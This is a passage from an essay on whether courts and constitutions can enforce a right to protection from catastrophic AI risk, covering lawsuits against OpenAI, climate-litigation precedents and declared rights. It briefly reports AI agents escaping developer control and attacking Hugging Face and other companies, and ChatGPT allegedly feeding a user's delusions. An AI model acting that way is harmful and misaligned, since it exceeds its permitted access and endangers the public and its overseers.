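Redressability failed because Hunt had sued only one company. If he had won, people in Hawaii could have carried on using comparable AI systems from OpenAI's competitors. Hunt argued that OpenAI dominated the market and that *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) allows relief against a major contributor to a problem even when others remain. In that case the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, although it was unclear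 how much such rules would slow global warming. Judge Otake distinguished the case on the ground that Congress had authorized that type of challenge. When Congress gives people a procedural right to protect their concrete interests, they don't have to meet all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy. Hunt had no such statute. (Massachusetts was also a state losing its own coastline to the sea, which the Supreme Court thought important.)

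The public trust claim had a different defect. The Hawaii constitution requires "the State and its political subdivisions" to conserve natural resources, and OpenAI is neither. Hunt replied that government offices in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them. The judge dismissed this claim for good. Drafters of a new right could avoid the problem by following another section of the same article, which gives each person a right to a clean and healthful environment and lets anyone enforce it against "any party, public or private." With that wording, a right to protection from AI catastrophe would let people sue developers directly, though a plaintiff in federal court would still need standing.

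Judge Otake gave Hunt until October 8 to rewrite the other four claims. Hunt filed an amended complaint and asked again for an injunction, and on October 9 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI argued that potential future harms were still not an injury and that an order against one company would not cure them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). The outcome of the renewed request is unclear.

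### Cousart v. OpenAI

*Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024) is less relevant than Judge Otake made it sound when she cited it as a dismissal of a complaint about "AI's risks to humanity." The plaintiffs were consumers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of training ChatGPT on stolen personal data, according to Brittain (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*. Their 204-page complaint spent more than three pages on copyright, although they made no copyright claim. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it in a two-page order because its distractions made the legal claims nearly impossible to assess, and he invited a shorter version.

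In *Cousart*, Judge Chhabria accepted that AI may raise grave concerns for society but told the plaintiffs they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting." The remark has been popular with AI companies' defenders, but the ruling was about a badly drafted complaint and doesn't establish that people who fear an AI catastrophe lack standing.

### Could a citizen enforce the testing duty?

Suppose the Constitution did impose the testing duty on private companies, and a citizen sued to stop a developer from releasing an untested frontier model next week.

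The citizen would do better to cite the catastrophe that the test might prevent as the injury, because a missing test affects everybody equally and hurts nobody by itself. Death is a concrete harm, and the Supreme Court held in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) that a concrete harm can count as an injury even when many people share it.

A plaintiff would have difficulty showing that the harm is likely enough. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk over a century is about one in a thousand per year if spread evenly, and that is for all models together. This is far from "certainly impending," but the Supreme Court has sometimes required only a "substantial risk," and lower courts have accepted much smaller probabilities. In 2006, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide that gave each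 person about a one in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so the court could infer that the rule would cause cancer in two to four of them.

That reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill either all of a group's members or none of them. The cancer figure also came from a scientific calculation about ozone and ultraviolet light, while the AI figures are disputed judgments about something that has never happened.

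How hard it is to prove causation depends on the type of catastrophe. If the model escapes control, the link to the developer is fairly direct. If a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen, the developer will argue that the terrorist's independent choice caused the harm. Redressability should be easier to show than it was for Hunt, because the testing duty applies to every developer and "do not release this model until a tester has approved it" is a simple order, though it would not stop a foreign laboratory.

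Congress could help by passing a statute that lets people sue over untested releases, but it cannot remove the need for an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as possible matches for people on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A federal statute let them sue, but the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses had standing to seek damages. The other 6,332 did not, because an error that stayed in the company's files had not harmed them. A risk of future harm can support an injunction if it is imminent and substantial enough.

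In November 2024 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, applied this rule to OpenAI. Two news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet, alleged that OpenAI had violated a federal statute by removing author names and other copyright information from articles it used for training. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024) reports that McMahon dismissed the case because removing the information without spreading the articles had no adverse effect on the outlets. The National Law Review notes that she also refused to treat the chance that ChatGPT might reproduce their articles as a substantial risk. A citizen with a statutory right to sue over an untested model would therefore still have to convince a judge that the model was dangerous.

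### Who can get into court now?

People whom a chatbot has already hurt can show an injury much more easily. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue. OpenAI had objected that the family was already suing over the same events in state court, and standing was not at issue. Survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and victims' families also sued OpenAI. The company responded that established law does not recognize their claims, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

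These suits can also seek changes to the product. In one described by the Tech Justice Law Project, a user who blames ChatGPT for a psychological break wants an injunction as well as damages. In federal court, a past injury alone does not entitle someone to an injunction against future conduct. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court let a man sue for damages after police put him in a chokehold, but refused him an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that the police would probably choke him again. A person harmed by a chatbot would have even more trouble using that injury to block a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

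In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval. This requirement is close to the testing duty but stricter in one respect, because it applies before development rather than before release. In the motion, Uthmeier quotes OpenAI's leaders on the dangers and tells the company that Florida is "answering your cry for help," according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

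Uthmeier relies partly on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back. The provision that Florida cites makes an injunction effective "throughout the state," so it might not restrict what OpenAI does in California. A few days before the motion, OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. If granted, the motion would take the decision to resume away from the company while the case lasts. It was still pending in mid-November.

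*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts on October 14. They complain mainly about risks to children and other vulnerable users, but they also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values. California sued on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. His complaint alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it is being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

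California is in a better position than Florida because OpenAI has its headquarters in California. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees two possible benefits from the suit. A judge could order better monitoring of AI agents and other safeguards, and discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might prevent both.

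These officials sued in state courts, which Article III does not bind. In federal court, even a government has to prove an injury. The United States sued Hawaii in 2025 to stop the state from bringing a climate case against energy companies, arguing that the case would raise energy costs and interfere with foreign policy. The federal court in Hawaii found that the government had failed to show injury, causation or redressability, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026).

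Private groups are also suing in state court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to an unfair practice. Another nonprofit, LASST, claims this kind of loss in a separate suit over the Hugging Face attack, saying it spent staff time and resources on the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Hugging Face, which could most easily show an injury, has not joined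 that suit. A federal court would probably reject LASST's theory, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by advocating against something.

The plaintiffs in these cases rely on consumer and nuisance laws written for other problems, not on a right to protection. A judge might reasonably doubt that a legislature that banned unfair business practices meant to let a court halt an industry.

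### Why the US Constitution rarely requires protection

A plaintiff with standing would still have to show that the government breached a constitutional duty. The main obstacle is *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). County social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney was being abused, but had not removed him from his father. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the social workers had not violated his constitutional rights. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive people of life or liberty without due process, and the majority read this as limiting the state's own actions, not as guaranteeing protection from other people. It added that Wisconsin's voters could create a duty to protect by ordinary law.

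If the Constitution didn't oblige a county to rescue a child it knew to be in danger, it probably doesn't oblige Congress to regulate AI companies. European judges and the UN Human Rights Committee, by contrast, derive a positive obligation from the right to life.

*DeShaney* has exceptions. The state must protect people it holds in custody, and most federal appeals courts also recognize a duty when officials themselves create or worsen a danger. A plaintiff might argue that the federal government has worsened the danger from AI by promoting rapid development. But the appeals court for the western states held in *Sinclair v. City of Seattle* (2023) that the danger must threaten the plaintiff in particular, and an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone.

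The most ambitious attempt to get around *DeShaney* was *Juliana v. United States*. In 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government for encouraging the use of fossil fuels despite knowing the danger. A trial judge in Oregon ruled in 2016 that they could claim a right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life. In January 2020 the appeals court dismissed the case two to one. The majority accepted that some plaintiffs had real injuries and that federal policy had contributed to them. One plaintiff had left home because of water shortages, and another had repeatedly evacuated because of floods. But the plaintiffs wanted a government plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, and the majority held that no federal court could order or supervise one, because doing so would require too many policy decisions over too many years.

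The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government's conduct to shutting down the only defenses against an approaching asteroid. She argued that the Constitution does not allow the government to destroy the nation deliberately, and that courts can enforce at least that limit. Her dissent is about as close as an American judge has come to recognizing a right against existential risk. The plaintiffs then asked only for a declaration of their rights, but the appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2024. By the time the Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025, the case had gone nearly ten years without a trial.

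State constitutions can go further. Montana's guarantees a "clean and healthful environment," and in *Held v. Montana* 16 young people used it to challenge a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. They won at trial in August 2023, and the Montana Supreme Court upheld the decision 6–1 in December 2024. The state had argued that its emissions made no difference to the global climate, which the justices compared to jumping off a bridge because everyone else has. Judge Otake took a very different attitude to OpenAI's competitors.

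The courts struck down the restriction but did not order Montana to cut emissions or refuse any permit, and in 2025 the legislature rewrote the law to limit which emissions agencies must assess. Judges can strike down a law more easily than they can order a new program. An AI equivalent would be a constitutional challenge to a state law that forbade officials to consider catastrophic risk. Such a challenge would not help much where the problem is that no law exists.

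### Courts that ordered governments to act

Several courts outside the United States have ordered governments to do more about a danger that lies mostly in the future, all in climate change cases.

In *Urgenda* the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in December 2019 that the Netherlands had to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government was on course for a cut of about 20 percent. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court read the Convention's "real and immediate risk" test broadly, holding that a risk can be immediate if it directly threatens people, even if the harm is decades away. It also rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, because every country has to do its share.

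The court took the figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, which had reported that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020. The Netherlands had planned on 30 percent until 2011. The judges chose the bottom of the IPCC's range and let the government decide how to reach it. The government closed one coal plant early and restricted others. Emissions in 2020 were about 25 percent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic.

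Germany's Constitutional Court took a different approach in *Neubauer*, decided in March 2021. A 2019 law required a 55 percent cut in emissions by 2030 but did not specify later cuts in enough detail. The court found that the law threatened young people's freedom. Germany's scientific advisers had estimated that the country could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 on, and the law allowed most of that to be emitted by 2030. Later governments would then have to impose drastic restrictions on nearly everything people do. The court did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change, since legislators have wide discretion in how they meet it. It gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out a path beyond 2030. The legislature acted within months and also raised the 2030 target to 65 percent.

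The European Court of Human Rights followed in April 2024 with *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case brought by an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and by four individual women. The Court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent national limit on emissions. It rejected the four individuals' claims because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it allowed the association to sue on its members' behalf. The Court let Switzerland choose its own measures, under the supervision of the Council of Europe's member governments. In June 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The supervising governments asked for more information in March 2025.

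In July 2025 the International Court of Justice concluded unanimously that states owe each other a duty to use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. A state in breach may have to stop the wrongful conduct and pay for the damage. The opinion may help people who want governments to regulate AI companies, but it is advisory, and the United States does not accept the court's general jurisdiction over disputes.

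### Would the same reasoning work for AI?

In AI claims, as in these cases, the danger crosses borders, may be irreversible, and comes largely from private companies that governments could regulate. The people with most to lose are young or unborn. Courts in the Netherlands, Germany and Strasbourg did not treat any of these features as a bar to a claim.

AI claims lack the scientific agreement that supports climate claims. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so a government that disputes them in court is contradicting something it has already accepted. AI has no equivalent, and the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and which brings together experts from many countries, describes deep disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI. The best official admission is probably the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which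 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. It would help a plaintiff show that governments knew of the danger, but it doesn't estimate how large the danger is.

The events of 2026 have improved the evidence somewhat. When Hunt sued, he could only predict what AI systems might do. A plaintiff can now point to agents that broke into real companies, and to developers' own statements that they could not prevent it. These incidents show that developers sometimes lose control of their systems, but a court would need separate evidence on whether a much more capable system would cause a catastrophe.

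AI also lacks a measurable target. Emissions are measured in tonnes, so a judge can compare a country's total with its share of a global budget. The usual measure for AI is the computation used to train a model, which is a rough guide to capability and a worse one to danger. No one can calculate how much more unregulated AI development could be allowed, although *Neubauer*'s logic seems to apply in principle, since a government that waits too long may end up imposing much harsher controls.

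A Dutch case shows why the missing number matters. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the products it sells, by 45 percent by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions, but found too little scientific agreement on what percentage should apply to a single company. A court might similarly accept that an AI developer owes the public a duty of care but be unable to say how much care that duty requires.

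*KlimaSeniorinnen* is probably the more promising precedent, because much of what Switzerland got wrong was procedural. The European Court wanted targets, a timetable, regular updates and a way to check progress. A court could similarly ask whether a government has assessed the risk from frontier models, set a threshold and made someone responsible for applying it, without deciding how likely extinction is. But the judges said they were adapting their usual rules to the special features of climate change, so another court could easily refuse to extend them to AI.

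### Should judges decide this at all?

One objection is that judges lack the expertise to enforce such a right. They would have to choose between AI researchers who disagree, with no background in the subject and only the evidence that two opposing sides present. A judge could halt a safe model and deprive people of its benefits, or declare a dangerous model safe and give it undeserved credibility. Courts handle difficult science in patent and pollution cases, but in those cases they usually have data on what has already happened.

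Federal judges also lack an electoral mandate. They serve for life, so voters who dislike their decision about how fast AI should develop cannot remove them. OpenAI made this point against Hunt when it said that the court would have to balance "competing society-wide policy interests." Hunt answered that he didn't trust the president or Congress with the decision because they had done nothing. His distrust is understandable, but voters can also choose inaction as a policy.

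People on the Effective Altruism Forum have objected to the idea because new rights invite obstructive lawsuits. Environmental law gives this worry some support. In February 2023 a California appeals court held up student housing in Berkeley because the university had not studied potential noise from students. The legislature changed the statute within the year, but changing a rule in the US Constitution would have taken an amendment. A right to protection from AI could attract suits from competitors who want to delay a rival's model, or from neighbors who don't want a data center. Even a weak case can be costly if a judge halts a release while the case proceeds.

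Defenders of judicial enforcement reply that a court can order a legislature to act without choosing the policy. The German judges set a deadline and let legislators write the new targets. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that it could not order parliament to pass a law with particular contents, and ordered only a result. Leaving the choice to elected representatives is a fairly good answer to the objection that judges lack a mandate. It only partly answers the objection that they lack expertise, because a judge must first decide that the existing safeguards are inadequate.

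It also depends on legislators obeying the court, and the Swiss reaction shows that they may not. In the United States, federal courts do not order Congress to pass statutes, and *Juliana* suggests that they will not order the executive to draw up a sweeping plan either. Some state courts have been bolder. Washington's constitution makes education the state's "paramount duty," and in 2012 its Supreme Court ruled in *McCleary v. State* that the legislature was not spending enough on schools. The court left the budget to the legislature, but in 2015 it began fining the state $100,000 a day for failing to produce an adequate plan. It ended the case in 2018, after the legislature had added billions of dollars in school funding. The Washington judges could compare what the state spent with what schools cost, but a court supervising an AI testing law would have to judge whether the tests identify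 dangerous models, which the testers themselves may not know.

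## What does a declared right achieve if no court enforces it?

The right to a long-term future in the 2021 proposal was likely to be useful only as an aspirational right that courts do not enforce. Many constitutions make promises of this kind about work, housing, the environment and, more recently, future generations. Philosophers disagree about whether such promises count as rights, and political scientists have tested whether governments keep them.

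### Can there be a right if nobody has the duty?

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) that a right to receive goods or services does not exist until an institution assigns someone the duty to provide them. She contrasts this with a right against interference, such as the right not to be tortured. Everyone has a duty not to torture, so a victim can identify the wrongdoer even in a country without working courts. But when a hungry person has been promised a right to food, nobody knows which of several billion people should have supplied the meal until an institution assigns the task. She thought that proclaiming such a right without creating the institution was a "bitter mockery" of the poor.

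By this standard, declaring a right to protection from AI catastrophe does not yet create one. A developer that recklessly kills people breaches a duty everyone already has, but preventing the deaths requires someone to design the tests, run them and have the power to stop a release.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg agreed that a right in the full sense is a valid claim against somebody, but in *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970) he also accepted a "manifesto sense" of the word, in which an unmet need is a claim on the world even if no particular person has to meet it yet. People who call such a need a right are urging governments to let it guide policy now and to turn it into a duty when they can. The economist Amartya Sen added in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004) that a duty can be real before anyone has defined it precisely. In his view, anyone able to help must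 at least consider seriously what they can reasonably do, which may include setting up the missing institution. Legislators who could create a testing agency would therefore owe it to the public to consider the idea seriously, though they would not necessarily have to create the agency.

Neither Feinberg nor O'Neill thinks a manifesto right lets anyone sue today. In practice, they disagree about whether announcing the right early helps create the duty, and the answer depends on what governments do afterward.

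Declaring a right that no court enforces could also weaken other rights. When the countries of Eastern Europe were writing new constitutions after communism, Cass Sunstein advised them in *Against Positive Rights* (1993) to leave out most rights such as those to work and fair pay. He argued that courts could not enforce these rights, and that citizens who saw the government ignore part of the constitution might come to regard free speech as a mere goal too. This is a reason to keep an unenforceable AI clause out of the US Constitution, where courts enforce most of the other rights. It is a much weaker objection to putting one in a policy document, or in a constitution that clearly labels its goals as goals.

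### India's directive principles

India's 1950 constitution sets out goals for the state in a separate list of "directive principles", an idea borrowed from Ireland's constitution. Under Article 37 no court can enforce them, but they are "fundamental in the governance of the country" and the state has a duty to apply them when making laws. K. T. Shah, a member of the assembly that wrote the constitution, compared them to a check that the bank would pay only when it was able. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, answered that a government that ignored them would have to explain itself to the voters.

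Article 45, the principle on education, told the state to try to provide free and compulsory schooling for all children up to 14 within ten years. When the deadline passed in 1960, millions of children were still out of school. In 1993 the Supreme Court relied on the unmet promise to hold that the enforceable right to life included schooling up to age 14. Parliament added an explicit right to education to the constitution in 2002 and passed a statute to carry it out in 2009. Feinberg's defenders can point out that the manifesto did become law. But it took more than half a century, too late for the children who were first promised schooling, and a similar delay would make an AI clause useless.

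Directive principles have more immediately helped governments that were already willing to act. When landowners challenged land reform in the early 1950s, the Supreme Court relied on the principles to find that the reform served a public purpose. An aspirational AI clause could similarly help a legislature defend the testing duty against a developer who calls it an arbitrary restriction on business, though it would do nothing to make the legislature pass the duty.

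### South Africa's middle course

South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and requires the state to take "reasonable legislative and other measures," within its available resources, to achieve the right progressively. In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v. Grootboom* (2000), the Constitutional Court had to decide what this meant for Irene Grootboom and about 900 other people, more than half of them children. They had left a flooded settlement near Cape Town for vacant land, where a sheriff enforcing an eviction order had their shacks bulldozed and burned, and they ended up living under plastic sheets on a sports field.

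The judges asked whether the government's housing program was reasonable. Most of it was, but it made no provision for people in desperate need who could not wait years for a permanent home. The Court declared that this gap violated the constitution and left the government to choose how to fill it. The judges did not order a house for each family, and they declined to define a minimum that everyone could demand.

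Sunstein, who had opposed such rights in 1993, praised the judgment because it respected limited budgets without making the promise meaningless. Others thought it too weak. Irene Grootboom died in 2008, still living in a shack. The same Court was firmer in 2002, when it ordered the government to lift restrictions on a drug that reduces mother-to-child transmission of HIV. In that case, the manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years, and the judges could identify exactly what was unreasonable.

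This approach suits catastrophic AI risk better than a right to a particular outcome, because the judge doesn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. She can ask whether the government has a program for frontier models, and whether it leaves out the worst cases, as the housing program left out the most desperate people. A government that tested models for bias but never for help with biological weapons would have trouble defending the omission. But a judge who defers to the government on what is reasonable may accept a weak program, such as voluntary audits. *Grootboom* also depended on a clause that imposed a duty on the state, and a court with the power to apply it, and the US Constitution has no similar clause.

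### Do governments keep constitutional promises?

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared what constitutions promised with how governments behaved between 1981 and 2010. They scored each constitution on the rights it contained and matched the scores with ratings of the government's conduct, such as whether it tortured prisoners or censored the press. They then sorted the constitutions into four types. Strong constitutions promised a lot and delivered it, modest ones promised little but delivered at least that much, weak ones promised and delivered little, and sham ones promised far more than the government delivered. The sham group, which included many authoritarian states, shows that a long list of rights is poor evidence of protection.

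A declared right may have an effect even where practice falls short of it, because practice might have been worse without it. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Versteeg tested more directly whether countries that adopt a right later respect it more. They separated rights that people exercise through organizations from rights that people exercise alone. Constitutional rights to form unions and political parties and to practice religion were associated with greater respect for those rights. Countries that adopted rights to free expression or free movement, or a ban on torture, showed no similar improvement.

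Their explanation is that an organization can defend its own right. A union has a reason to fight when the government threatens its existence, and it has the members, money and lawyers to do so. Most torture victims lack those resources. In another study, from 2017, Chilton and Versteeg found that adding rights to education and health care to a constitution did not detectably raise government spending on them. Part of the pattern may reflect the kind of country that adopts each right, since nobody can assign constitutions to countries at random. But the explanation fits the Dutch and Swiss climate cases, which a foundation and an association won.

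A right to protection from AI catastrophe falls on the unpromising side of this division. Everyone holds it, nobody exercises it through an organization, and each person's share of the danger is too small to be worth a lawsuit. The companies that would bear the cost are few, rich and well organized. Drafters could make the right more likely to have an effect by giving parts of it to groups that would use them, for instance by entitling nonprofits to see test results or AI company employees to report dangers to a regulator.

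### Promises to people who are not born yet

Future generations could lose the most in an existential catastrophe, and more and more constitutions mention them. For *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araujo and Koessler (2021) searched all written national constitutions, past and present, and found that protection for future generations had spread from a handful to 81 of 196, or 41 percent. Their working paper came from the Legal Priorities Project, the group of lawyers that Bliss observed.

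The share is higher in the European Union, where *Constitutional Protections for Future Generations Among EU Member States* (Belderbos, 2025) counted such clauses in 15 of 27 countries. That count also includes references to sustainable development. Most of the clauses are about the environment, and their legal force differs greatly between countries.

Belgium's clause, added in 2007, commits every level of government to sustainable development, "taking into account the solidarity between the generations." The Constitutional Court has no jurisdiction over the clause, but held in 2016 that it could consider it when reviewing other rights, such as the right to a healthy environment. Even then, the Court leaves legislators wide discretion. Belderbos also found that when Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau warned in 2024 about the risks of debt and unsustainable farming to future generations, it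 relied largely on the United Nations' development goals rather than on the constitution. If officials whose job is sustainable development hardly use the clause, it probably has little influence on the rest of the government.

Austria's version dates from 2013 and concerns the use of natural resources. Twelve children and young people used constitutional rights to challenge a climate law that set no binding emissions cuts after 2020. The Constitutional Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds. Belderbos sees a precedent in the Court's recognition that the clause was relevant, but that seems optimistic given the dismissal. A claim about AI would be even harder to win, because software is not a natural resource.

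Wales instead passed an ordinary statute, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of later generations. The Act also created a commissioner to look after later generations' interests. According to Belderbos, a 2022 review judged the Act a success overall and found that the government and public bodies had engaged with it positively, but the commissioner's own office wrote the review.

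Whether future people can hold rights now is also disputed. Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, argues that they can't, because nobody can identify the holders or specify what each is owed. On this view, the language of future rights is also unnecessary, because constitutions already impose duties on the state that can protect future conditions. Using it may also distract from what present governments owe. The argument is about climate change but applies equally well to AI. A duty to test frontier models would protect people born in 2200 without anyone having to decide what rights they have today, and a living person or an agency could enforce it.

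### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The United States has already tried an aspirational declaration on AI. On October 4, 2022, a year after its leaders first called for one, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It set out five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before deployment, reduce the risks they find and keep monitoring it.
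- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Systems should not treat people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability.
- **Data privacy.** People should have a say in how others collect and use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a decision that affects them.
- **Human alternatives and fallback.** Where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and reach a person who can fix a mistake.

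The principle on safety came close to the testing duty. It called for independent evaluation and listed not deploying the system as one possible result of testing. But a disclaimer at the front stated that the document was nonbinding and was not US government policy, so developers were not required to do any of this testing.

The Blueprint also did not discuss catastrophic risks such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. It applied to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Its examples of unsafe technology included hospital software that gave false warnings of sepsis and tracking tags that stalkers used to follow people. One could read "unsafe systems" broadly enough to include a model that helps terrorists, but the detailed guidance did not specify what the developer of such a model should test for.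 OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint came out, and the political debate soon turned to risks the Blueprint had left out.

The Blueprint's effect is hard to judge. The White House announced a list of related agency actions on the day of publication, but many were already under way and rested on older statutes. In May 2022, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used a 1974 law to tell lenders that they must explain why they refuse someone credit, even if a complex algorithm made the decision. California's legislature endorsed the Blueprint's five principles in 2023, in a resolution that had no legal force either.

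The clearest effect came through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required the White House budget office to write minimum practices for the government's own use of AI, drawing on the Blueprint and on a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The resulting memo of March 2024 required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, assess its impact and monitor it. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply by December 1, 2024, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. So in about 18 months, some of the Blueprint's principles became instructions that officials had to follow. Feinberg thought a manifesto right could have this kind of effect, though the instructions applied to agencies and affected private developers only as suppliers.

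President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website. The Blueprint had never bound anyone, so nobody had to repeal it. The budget office replaced the 2024 memo that April. The new version still required what it called high-impact AI to have testing before deployment, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal, but it dropped the earlier memo's specific requirements on algorithmic discrimination. The new administration had very different politics but kept the practices it also found useful for managing its own software, and the language of rights does not seem to have protected the ones it disliked.

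### Europe's rights-based AI law

The European Union, by contrast, has binding AI rules, which many scholars describe as an expression of fundamental rights. The most influential of these scholars, Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford, argues in *Digital Empires* (2023) that Europe regulates technology to protect autonomy, democracy and fairness, while the United States puts markets first.

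Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, think this takes European rhetoric too literally. They compare European and American law on data privacy, cybersecurity, health care, labor and misinformation. They argue that rights in EU law work mainly as tools for managing risk, balancing interests and keeping a union of many states stable, and they trace this to Europe's long history of conflict between fragmented powers. They object that the "rights-based" label gives EU rules an undeserved advantage, since a country that regulates differently appears to care less about rights. They don't claim that the American approach is better, but they want supporters of the EU model to show with evidence that it works.

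The criticism goes too far if it means that rights have no independent effect in Europe. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, because it interfered too much with privacy. The EU had adopted that law to help fight terrorism and serious crime, so the judges put a right ahead of the EU's own risk management. But the right in that case was a right against interference, and it was in a charter that the Court can enforce.

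For catastrophic risk, Mei and Sag's description seems accurate. The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of the most capable models and leaves regulators to enforce them. A citizen who fears a catastrophe has no right under the Act to demand a test. That may disappoint someone who wants a fundamental right, but O'Neill would probably prefer this arrangement to a right that no regulator enforces, because it is clear who has to do what.

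### Putting AI into constitutions

Greece came closest in 2026 to adding a general clause on AI to a national constitution. In May, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis proposed a provision stating that AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society," with its risks mitigated and its advantages fully realized. He told lawmakers that the revision should "take care of the world that will host our children," according to the Associated Press' *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026).

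Changing the Greek constitution takes two parliaments with an election in between. The current parliament only decides which articles the next one may amend (Grigoriadis, *Greece's Constitutional Amendment Proposal*, 2026). If at least 180 of the 300 members agree, the next parliament can adopt the final text with 151 votes. If between 151 and 179 agree, the next one needs 180. On July 27, the AI clause, which would become Article 5B, received 161 votes in favor and 94 against, while 39 members answered "present" (Newsit, *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*, 2026). No proposal reached 180 in the second vote in September either, so all will need 180 after the election (Mareta, *Greece is revising its constitution*, 2026). The election must take place by July 2027.

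The clause still has a chance. myportal.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* reports that PASOK, a center-left opposition party, answered "present" on articles it agrees need revision. The votes for the AI clause and the "present" answers total 200. But opposition parties distrust the government's motives, and Grigoriadis suspects the whole revision is partly an attempt to distract voters from corruption scandals.

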